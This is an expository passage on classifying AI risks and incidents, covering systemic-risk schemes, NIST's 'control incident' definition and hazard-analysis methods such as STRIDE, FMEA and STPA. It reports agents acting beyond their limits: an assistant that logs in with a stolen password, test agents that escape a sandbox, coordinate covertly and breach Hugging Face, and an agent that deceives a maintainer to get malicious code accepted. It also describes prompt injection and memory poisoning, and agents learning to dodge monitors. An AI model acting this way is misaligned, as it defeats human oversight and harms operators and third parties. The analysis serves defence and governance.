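Risto Uuk and colleagues concentrate on general-purpose AI. Their 13 categories of systemic risk (again in the general sense), as listed by Irigoyen and colleagues, are control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The list is broad but, like OWASP's lists, it mixes different kinds of entry. The economy is something AI could damage, warfare is a way of causing damage, and irreversibility is a property of the damage. An AI-run war that permanently ruined a country's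 economy would fit at least three categories.

### One crash and four remedies

Suppose the accounting firm allows its email assistant to pay clients' bills, and later move their spare cash between banks and investment funds. The assistant is faster and cheaper than the staff. Rival firms start to lose clients, so they buy similar agents. After six years, agents from a dozen vendors manage most small companies' cash, and few accountants remember how to do it themselves. The agents all have a sensible instruction to sell any investment that starts to fall before it falls further.

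One morning a false rumour about a fund makes a few agents sell. The price drops, other agents sell too, and by noon thousands of companies can't pay wages.

A simple sum shows how a gradual handover can end so suddenly. Suppose every dollar of sales causes agents to sell another r dollars' worth. If r is below 1, an initial sale of S dollars leads to total sales of:

S + rS + r²S + … = S / (1 − r)

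In the first year, when agents manage little of the money, r might be 0.5, and a sale of $10 million would grow to $20 million. If r rises to 0.9, the same sale grows to $100 million, and at 0.99 it grows to $1 billion. At 1 or above, selling continues until somebody stops it or the agents have nothing left to sell. Each firm that buys an agent raises r only slightly, so no firm has a strong reason not to buy one.

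Critch and Russell describe a similar but smaller event, the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage, but this would be harder in the invented case because the people who once did the work have left or forgotten how.

| Scheme | Category | Remedy it points to |
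|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | A public body that watches how different companies' systems interact |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Safety rules that bind all competitors |
| Shah and colleagues | Structural risk | New norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative risk | Regulators in many sectors who share warning signs |

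Critch and Russell propose that companies file reports on their use of computing and communications, much as they already report on their finances. A public body would use the reports to find dangerous interactions that no single company can see, and would check that people can still shut the systems down. For example, it might notice that agents from a dozen vendors all sell in response to the same signal.

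The remedy for an AI race would take effect earlier, while firms were still handing over control. If the law required every firm to have a person approve large transfers, a cautious firm would not lose clients to a reckless one. The rule might also keep r low, because people would take longer to approve the sales and could ask whether the rumour was true.

Under the DeepMind scheme, a vendor could conclude that the crash falls outside its safety plan. Testing each agent for mistakes would probably not have prevented the crash, since each sale made sense for the client. Shah and colleagues argue, however, that their research can help governments indirectly. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen behaviour, a regulator could require agents to sell slowly during a panic, and developers could comply.

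Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A banking regulator alone might track sales by agents but ignore the collapse of local news, which is one reason a false rumour could spread unchecked. For decisive risks, she instead recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. That would have done little in this story, because none of the agents needs to be especially advanced.

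A small change in the facts can alter the classification. If a single vendor had supplied all the agents, the answer to Critch and Russell's first question would change. The crash would then be Type 2 if the vendor had expected only a few customers. For that type, they suggest designing systems to act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. They give the example of a chatbot that can safely send one person to Central Park for lunch but would fill the park if a million copies gave the same advice. The crash would be Type 4 if the vendor had foreseen it and carried on because the product was profitable, and the remedy would be outside audits that the vendor couldn't refuse.

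The four remedies are compatible, and a rich government could adopt all of them. If a government could afford only one, its choice would depend partly on which classification scheme its advisers had used.

### Is this the classification of speculation?

Critics can object that most of these schemes classify imagined scenarios rather than observed events, so their categories cannot be checked against real examples. Detailed scenarios may also seem more likely than they are. If a scenario has seven steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 21% chance of happening, although other chains could lead to the same outcome.

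Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI ethics and AI safety as competing for scarce attention and funding, so money spent on imagined disasters may leave less for people whom AI already harms. Jackson and colleagues, who favour more work on catastrophic risk, concede that most of it is still qualitative. Analysts have few ways to assign probabilities to the scenarios or compare their importance, so it is hard to set priorities with them.

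Shah and colleagues describe what they call the evidence dilemma. Developers have to prepare for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole before there is clear evidence that a system has a dangerous capability, because society can't wait for accidents and then write rules, as it can for most products. Hendrycks and colleagues also want people to ask what could go wrong before it does.

This reply is a convincing argument for studying rare disasters in advance, but it would also justify studying almost any disaster, however fanciful. Shah and colleagues therefore consider only risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and leave more speculative ones for later. Researchers can also test parts of a proposed route to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how disruptions combine, and a financial regulator could estimate r by letting agents trade in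 an artificial market before they manage real money.

More drastic measures should require stronger evidence. Public control of all general-purpose AI would be a drastic step to take based on a story. Keeping a few people in each firm who can pay wages by hand is a much smaller step, and they would be useful after a market crash, a cyberattack on the bank or the bankruptcy of the assistant's vendor. Avin and colleagues recommend prioritising factors that contribute to several catastrophes. Measures that address such factors can also be chosen without knowing which catastrophe will come first.

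## Where does an AI system that acts without instruction fit?

By the summer of 2026, AI developers were reporting small, real cases of AI agents breaking rules without being asked to, which writers on catastrophe had mostly had to imagine until then. Security taxonomies have no obvious place for these cases. In NIST's attack taxonomy the AI system is the target, and in analyses of misuse it is a criminal's tool, but in both a person intends the harm.

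Suppose the accounting firm tells its email assistant to get every overdue bill paid by Friday. Large payments need the approval of a partner, who is on holiday. The assistant finds her password in an old email, logs in as her and approves the payments. The firm wanted the bills paid, but it didn't want the assistant to bypass the partner's approval. No stranger sent the assistant an instruction, and nobody tampered with the model.

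### Harm without an attacker

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* separates three sources of risk that arise when software acts on a model's output:

- The model reads adversarial data, such as the invoice with the hidden instruction.
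- The model is insecure, for example because someone poisoned its training data.
- The model takes actions that harm security even though no adversary has supplied any input. It may pursue misaligned objectives, or engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

The stolen password belongs under harm without adversarial inputs. Investigators can classify it this way only by ruling out an attacker, which may be slow because any of the thousands of messages the assistant has read could contain a hidden instruction. Harm can also come from both the data and the model, as when a phrase in an email triggers a backdoor in a poisoned model.

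The Technology Policy Institute (2026), which summarised comments sent to CAISI, reported that respondents worried most about indirect prompt injection. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore wanted at least one fixed rule outside the model. For example, the firm's payment software could refuse any large transfer without a code from the partner's phone. This rule would block the transfer whether a stranger, a poisoner or the assistant itself had started it. The cause matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide what to repair.

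Microsoft's AI red team had already published a *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. It classifies failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or older problems that agents make worse. An attacker who inserts a malicious agent into a group of agents causes a new security failure. Misinterpreting an instruction, as the assistant did with the Harris files, is an older safety failure. A new safety failure occurs when an agent puts its objective ahead of everything else. Microsoft's example is an agent that must always make room for new entries in a database, and deletes all the existing entries when storage runs low.

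The stolen password resembles the database case, but it also breaches security, so it fits on both sides of the main division in Microsoft's classification. Microsoft's experiment shows how hard it can be to establish that an agent acted alone. The team sent an email assistant a message that planted in its long-term memory an instruction to forward later emails on a certain subject. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% once the team had told the assistant to check its memory before replying. Someone who saw only the forwarding might easily think the assistant had done it unprompted.

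NIST then proposed a division for incidents rather than risks at a workshop in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates incidents in which AI is the "object", because someone attacks it, from those in which AI is the "subject", because its use or failure causes harm. The second group includes both reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended, and a criminal's use of a model to help make a bioweapon. The stolen password would therefore share a category with the bioweapon, although a person directed the AI only in the bioweapon case.

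Other people who handle incidents classify them differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional incidents, alongside user error. That fits the intentions of the assistant's firm, but the assistant used the password as part of a plan. A webcast from Antisyphon Training, a security training company, avoids the question of intent by putting "internally generated" incidents in a separate category from attacks on AI and criminals' use of it.

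### The control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave acts like the assistant's their own name in their *Key Practices* for training and evaluating agents. The National Law Review sets out the definition of an "SI control incident". SI, or "super intelligence", is the agencies' term for AI. The definition has several conditions:

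1. One or more agents take a significant action.
2. The action is uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it.
3. It compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, which may be explicit or implicit.
4. The purpose of those measures was to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight.

Using the stolen password probably meets all four. The firm may never have written "do not log in as a partner", but an implicit policy is enough, as it is in CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. The approval rule existed so that a person would check large payments. Whether the payments were significant is a matter of judgement, and a firm that moves millions might judge them differently from a small one.

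The October definition of a control incident doesn't require harm, but Raunak and Cihon's May working definition of incidents with AI as the subject does. If an agent secretly copied itself to another computer and then did nothing, it would have caused a control incident under the October definition but no incident under the May one. Not requiring harm makes sense for a developer, who would want to know about the copy before it did anything.

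An "SI control near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If a monitor had read the assistant's plan and stopped it before it used the password, that would have been a near-miss. The category is useful because a near-miss can expose the same weakness as an incident without the harm.

Both terms cover much smaller events than "loss of control" usually does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The firm, by contrast, could reverse the payments and change the password. Control incidents are therefore not necessarily near-catastrophes, although some could be early signs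 of a catastrophe.

The practices are voluntary, and accounting firms are not their main audience. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, singles out advanced agents that developers have not yet released, some with reduced safeguards. Developers sometimes remove safeguards during tests to find out what a model can do. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

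### Why a hijacked agent doesn't count

If the assistant forwards the payroll because of the hidden instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the instruction didn't come from the firm. They also treat an action as instructed when the agent acts on a backdoor that somebody planted deliberately. "Uninstructed" therefore means that neither the agent's owner nor anyone else directed it.

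This exclusion exists because different causes call for different investigations, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains. After the invoice attack, the firm looks for the sender and for other messages from him. The stolen password case has no sender, so the vendor has to ask why the model chose that route and whether other customers' assistants would do the same.

Critics say investigators cannot apply the test when they most need it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article points out that an agent's intent is often unknown during an incident, when investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents.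 What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. Both companies sell products for the approach they recommend, but the practical point is right. The firm should cut off the assistant's access in the first hour, no matter who directed it.

That is a reason to delay the classification rather than abandon it. The agencies ask operators to keep time-stamped records of what an agent read, the reasoning it wrote and the actions it attempted, including those the controls rejected. With these records, investigators could find the planted instruction in Microsoft's experiment and change the classification.

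Some cases will remain hard to classify even with good records. Suppose the stranger uses the invoice to request only the payroll file, and the assistant also switches off the firm's activity log so that nobody will interrupt it. The stranger directed the leak but not the tampering with the log, so the episode includes both an instructed and an uninstructed action. The Harris files are hard to classify for a different reason. The accountant did tell the assistant to get rid of them, but the agencies' definition doesn't settle whether an action counts as directed when the agent has misunderstood the direction.

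### The overlap with cybersecurity incidents

The agencies compare their new category, the control incident, with the cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, for example when an agent breaks out of its limits and damages someone else's computers.

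| | Cybersecurity incident | No cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Control incident** | An agent under test breaks into another company's computers | A warehouse agent moves a robot arm in a way its operator forbade |
| **No control incident** | A hidden instruction makes the assistant forward the payroll | The assistant gives a client the wrong tax deadline |

The agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and use of physical machinery. The stolen password could also be a cybersecurity incident, because the assistant logged in to an account it had no right to use.

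The boundary is less clear than the table suggests, because some official definitions of a cybersecurity incident don't require an attacker. Control Global's *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (2024) quotes one from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress. That definition includes violations of security or acceptable-use policies, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". If the warehouse's security policy covered the robot arm, an incident team using this definition could move the case to the left-hand column. Classifying the case as a control incident also records the agent's part, which a report about the damaged system alone could omit.

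### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, suffered an intrusion from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents whose hacking skills it had been testing had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reports that the agents had left a restricted test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a benchmark. They had exploited several weaknesses to do so, one of them previously unknown.

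METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' conduct in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The classification depends on the scheme:

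| Scheme | Where the intrusion goes |
|---|---|
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Nowhere, because the AI agents did the attacking |
| CAISI's January request | Harm without adversarial inputs |
| Raunak and Cihon | AI as the subject; a malfunction, probably reward hacking |
| The October practices | A control incident that is also a cybersecurity incident |
| Yampolskiy | Before deployment; by mistake or independently |
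| MIT's causal taxonomy | AI or human; intent disputed; before deployment, if only the developer was using the models |
| MIT's domain taxonomy | AI system safety, failures and limitations; the subdomain is open to dispute |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs or organisational risks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake |

The October label fits the facts well, because the agents compromised the controls that confined them to a test. But the label was not available at first. Until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, an investigator at Hugging Face could see an intrusion but had little means of knowing whether a person had ordered it.

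When several agents act together, it can be unclear which of them were "uninstructed". Suppose a few agents proposed the attack on the board and the others followed. If those few count as an adversarial source, the followers acted on instructions and only the first few caused a control incident. It seems better to judge the group as a whole, which the definition allows by referring to "one or more" agents. This will be harder when the agents belong to different companies, because one company's uninstructed agent is then an outside attacker to another.

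A coder using MIT's domain taxonomy has to choose a single subdomain. "AI pursuing its own goals" is a natural choice, but the coder could also defend "dangerous capabilities", because the agents' hacking skills made the intrusion possible, or "multi-agent risks", because the agents cooperated. A security specialist might instead choose "security vulnerabilities and attacks", which belongs to a different domain.

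### Did the agents intend it?

MIT's causal taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Anyone classifying a harm must therefore decide whose goal they mean. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skills and did not expect them to enter another company's systems, so for OpenAI the harm was unintentional. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to do well on the test. If they expected to gain access, the intrusion was intentional under MIT's wording, even if they did not aim to harm Hugging Face.

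Reports differ on why the agents broke in. Lebanon24, relaying an account from *MIT Technology Review*, says they were looking for solutions to problems they couldn't solve. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR's finding deserves more weight because METR itself investigated the agents' reasoning. The classification under MIT's facet is the same either way, because in both accounts the break-in served a goal, but the fix depends on which account is right. A developer could remove the first motive by keeping the answers where no agent could reach them, but an agent trying to understand its scorer may look for other ways to influence its score.

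An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of its goals. The Mitiga executive advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and check it against logs that the agent couldn't alter. Logs can show that an agent entered a system and what it opened there, but not what it expected to happen.

As with the invoice, the coding depends on how an author words the risk. "AI agents may break into other companies' systems to pass a test" would be coded as AI and intentional, while "developers may fail to contain the agents they are testing" would be coded as human and unintentional.

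### Misalignment, mistake or misconfiguration?

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the agents knew they were causing harm. Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. This explanation supports classifying the behaviour as misalignment, because their scheme counts a learned bias as knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, since training could have rewarded persistence in general without teaching the agents anything about other companies' property.

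Calling an incident a "misconfiguration" attributes it to the test environment instead. Three incidents at Anthropic illustrate this. The Space Lab reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' task in these exercises was to break in. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

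A model that believed this would have had reason to think its targets were imaginary. Under the DeepMind scheme, that is a mistake resulting from the misconfiguration. It is also doubtful that the break-ins were uninstructed, since the operator had told the models to attack something, although not those organisations. However, the agencies list "exploiting a weakness introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, so human error alone doesn't exclude a case from that category.

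Misconfiguration explains less of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's isolation was inadequate, but the agents had to exploit weaknesses to get past it, and nobody could have configured a system against a particular flaw that was still unknown. The agencies expect this to happen again and advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit such gaps. Following this advice would mean using several barriers, so that an agent that got through one would still be contained.

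An investigator could use more than one of these labels for the same incident. Misconfiguration describes the barrier, while misalignment and mistake describe what the agent knew when it crossed the barrier. Recording the two separately is useful because closing the network connection and retraining the agent to change what it has learned to do are separate repairs.

If a developer retrains an agent by penalising it every time a monitor catches it breaking rules, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor instead of obeying the rules. The October practices therefore include "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind an incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

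### One event, several records

OpenAI and Hugging Face need different guidance for the July intrusion. NIST's report on its May workshop, IR 8621, describes plans to revise its standard advice on responding to incidents. According to MeriTalk, a Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. OpenAI's side of the intrusion belongs in Part B or in the separate practices for highly capable agents. Hugging Face would mainly need ordinary advice about intruders.

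The workshop's participants also doubted that existing procedures would work on agents, and ExecutiveGov lists several of their reasons. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise says that existing frameworks don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

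The developer holds much of the evidence and may be late to notify victims. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach by one of its agents, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach of three companies. A victim that kept logs for 90 days, which TechRadar calls typical, would have had six days left to save them in the Australian case and would already have lost them in the Google case.

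Late disclosure also makes totals unreliable. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but put the real number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Lebanon24 attributes six incidents in 141,006 evaluations to an unnamed laboratory, presumably Anthropic, which had first reported three.

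Rates from different tests are not comparable either. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Eurasia Review warns against reading the 8% as a failure rate for commercial systems, because the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do. Totals also depend on what is counted. The institute counted 19 separate actions in those ten runs, and the Hugging Face intrusion would be about 700 cases if counted by agent but one if counted by victim.

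In one of the British runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. He refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. But the agent had already deceived an outsider, and the agencies list unauthorised communication with external parties as an example of a control incident, so the episode looks like a near-miss only if the code is considered alone.

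Eurasia Review proposes a common form for such reports, which would record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the agent and what effects followed. Investigators would not have to decide whether the agent was misaligned to fill in any of these entries. They could complete most of the form within days and add the cause when they knew it.

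## How do analysts find risks that are not yet on a list?

Taxonomies and incident reports mostly record dangers that people have already noticed. To find others before they cause harm, analysts break a system into parts and ask the same questions about each part. Security and safety engineers have several methods for doing this.

| Method | What analysts start with | What they ask | What they produce |
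|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling with STRIDE | A diagram of how data moves | How could someone attack each element? | A list of threats, often with attack trees |
| FMEA | A list of components or steps | How could each one fail? | A ranked table of failures |
| HAZOP | A statement of what each function should do | How could it deviate from that? | Deviations, with causes and consequences |
| STPA | A diagram of who controls what | When would each command be unsafe? | Safety requirements linked to losses |

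To compare the results, suppose the accounting firm's email assistant reads each incoming message, searches the shared drive for files and drafts a reply. Replies without attachments go out immediately. An accountant must first approve any reply with an attachment, using a screen that shows the draft and the assistant's one-line description of the file.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling often starts with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the firm's diagram, clients, strangers and accountants are external entities, the assistant is a process, and the mailbox and shared drive are data stores. The data flows are arrows that show mail, files and replies moving between them.

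Analysts then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of six types of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes to the assistant as a client |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A former employee alters a client's bank details on the drive |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An accountant denies approving an attachment, and no record shows who did |
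| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A hidden instruction makes the assistant send out the payroll |
| Denial of service | Stopping others from using the system | Someone sends thousands of long emails and uses up the firm's monthly allowance for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger who can only send mail gets the assistant to open staff files |

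Not every type of threat applies to every element. A data store can leak, for example, but it can't impersonate a client. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies STRIDE in this way to a healthcare assistant built on a language model, and groups the resulting threats into ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on the model, and manipulation through prompts. The researchers took many of these threats from MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's list, so the diagram mainly helped them see where known attacks could occur.

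An attack tree shows how an attacker could carry out one particular threat. The goal goes at the top, and the branches are ways of reaching it or conditions it requires. Here the goal is to get the payroll file:

- Log in as an accountant and open the file, **or**
- get the assistant to send its contents, which requires **all** of these:
  - an email with a hidden instruction reaches the mailbox
  - the model follows the instruction
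  - the assistant can open the payroll
  - the reply leaves without anyone stopping it

Working out the last condition reveals a gap in the firm's rule. The accountant checks only attachments, so the assistant could send the payroll figures without approval by copying them into the body of a reply.

STRIDE is less helpful when there is no attacker. It gives an analyst no particular reason to think of an accountant who writes "get rid of the old Harris files". Its six types also fit machine learning awkwardly. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) broadens "tampering" to cover contaminated training data and "elevation of privilege" to cover jailbreaks, while *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh type for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. A new type helps analysts remember to check for an attack, but people add one only after they know about the attack. The original six can already lead an analyst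 to the payroll leak if the diagram shows that strangers' mail and the payroll reach the same model.

### Failures and deviations

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, needs no attacker. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual steps. Analysts list what each component or step should do and how it could fail. For each failure, they record its effect, its cause and any control that might detect it. They score severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores:

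Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

One component of the assistant, its search function, might return a file for Harrison Ltd when the client is Harris Ltd, because it matches parts of names. The effect would be a breach of confidentiality, and the control is the accountant's approval. An analyst using STRIDE could easily have missed this failure, since nobody is attacking the firm.

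The risk priority number helps a team decide what to fix first, but its arithmetic is unsound because it multiplies ranks, like places in a race, as if they were quantities. The hypothetical losses used earlier to explain expected harm illustrate the problem.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply goes to the wrong client | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 | $1,000 |
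| A hidden instruction sends all client files to an attacker | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | $7,000 |

The misdirected reply gets the higher number although its expected harm is one seventh of the leak's. The leak would cost 1,750 times as much, but its severity score is only about three times as high. A team can reduce the danger of such reversals by reviewing every failure with a high severity score, whatever the product of its scores. Even with better scores, analysts using FMEA generally consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook harm that arises when several parts all work as intended.

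In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team writes down what each function should do. They then use guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "other than" and "late" to identify possible deviations from that intent. For each plausible deviation, they look for causes, consequences and safeguards.

| Intended function | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
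| Read mail as information about what the sender wants | Other than | The model treats text in the mail as an instruction to follow |
| Open the client's file | As well as | The assistant also opens the file of a client with a similar name |
| Send the reply to the person who asked | More | The reply goes to everyone copied into the message |
| Send the reply to the person who asked | Late | Advice about a tax deadline arrives after the deadline |

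The "other than" deviation is prompt injection, and a team could find it this way without having heard of the attack. But they would have to write down that mail is supposed to be information, which may seem too obvious to mention.

This dependence on a clear intent is the main weakness of HAZOP for AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP for AI agents because the method assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and no adversary. Engineers can state how many litres a pump should move in an hour, so "more" and "less" have definite meanings, but "more" is much harder to define when the function is to help the staff.

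### Unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's account of accidents. In her view, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, most accidents in complex systems that rely on software start with unsafe interactions and poor control, even though each component is working as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which would go as follows for the assistant:

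1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts name the outcomes that people want to avoid, such as the exposure of a client's private data. They then name the hazards that could lead there. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here it is a reply that contains private data and is addressed to someone with no right to it.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The partners set rules for the accountants, the accountants approve or reject replies, and the assistant opens files and sends mail. The accountants' feedback is the draft and the description of the file.
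3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they consider whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out what could cause each unsafe command, or stop a safe one from having its effect.

For the accountant's approval, the third stage might produce this table:

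| Approval | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing | The accountant is away, and a client doesn't get a form that is due that day |
| Given when it should not be | She approves a reply with another client's file attached |
| In the wrong order | She approves the draft, and the assistant then changes the attachment |
| Valid for too long | One approval covers a whole conversation, so later attachments go out unchecked |

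In the last stage, the analysts ask why a careful accountant would approve the wrong file. She sees the assistant's description but not the file. If the search function has found Harrison Ltd's tax return, the description may read only "tax return, as requested". She has approved hundreds of accurate descriptions, and clients' complaints about wrong files go to the partners, so she never learns that the descriptions can mislead her.

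An analyst using FMEA might have counted her approval as a good control and lowered the detection score. An analyst using STPA examines the approval itself and can turn the findings into requirements. For example, the screen must show the file and its owner, and any change to a reply must cancel the approval.

Drawing the control structure takes time and judgement. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. They argue that the method at least makes these choices visible, so others can challenge them. Mylius responds to critics who consider STPA too laborious by citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The engineers found defects, and Google estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

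### What published analyses have found

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary. Rismani and colleagues later applied both to systems that generate images from text. They interviewed eight developers and evaluators, held workshops with 15 artists, and looked at how companies prepare training data, combine models into a product and offer it to users. They identified more than 50 potential failures and hazards without needing details of any particular model.

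Some of these risks were missing from the literature they knew. For instance, when they applied FMEA to preparing training data, they considered how a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. Artists from those groups might then be unable to generate images using their own vocabulary. Using STPA, they found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for engineers to build the right filters. Outside researchers would have trouble seeing this problem because they can test a finished model but rarely see how a company's teams work together.

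The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the methods work independently of lists. In the workshops, the researchers showed the artists a taxonomy of harms before discussing what could go wrong. The same lead author carried out both kinds of analysis, so some of the risks may have been found more through her knowledge than through the method. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened.

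Mylius applied STPA to an AI company whose researchers use an agent with access to confidential code. AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on how capable a model is and which protections it needs at each level, whereas Mylius found causes of harm among the people and procedures around the model. For example, security staff might lack the authority to stop the agent when managers want urgent work finished, or a safeguard might fail without any signal that it had failed. Mylius concedes that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

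Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar company, reconstructed from public documents. In the published rules, they found a named role that can expand a model's use before an audit, but none that can restrict it. Someone may have the power to restrict it without the public knowing. They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for harm that arises when ordinary variations combine, even though nothing has failed. One of their patterns resembles the problem with the accountant's screen. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

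*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the analysis closest to the email assistant, using the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email telling the user's colleagues about the change reveals the appointment.

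Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to start from what each person values. In their example, the user values privacy and the user's coworkers value prompt notice when a meeting moves, so the losses are a leak of private details and a late notice. The first rule they derived is that emails must leave out details that are private to the user, and the second is that everyone attending a meeting must get a notice when it moves. Software outside the AI model would enforce both rules. In a mathematical model of the agent, a checking program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. The program checked only sequences of limited length, and the rules work only if the system labels the user's appointment as private.

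### Starting from what the system can do

*Aspect-oriented hazard analysis* is a method for general-purpose AI from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Analysts using it start from properties of the AI system, which the framework calls aspects, rather than from components or commands. Jackson and colleagues list four kinds, shown here with examples for the assistant:

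| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do | Write in any client's style |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about a subject | How clients receive tax refunds |
| Affordance | What its surroundings allow it to do | Send mail from the firm's address |
| Impact domain | What it could affect | Clients' money |

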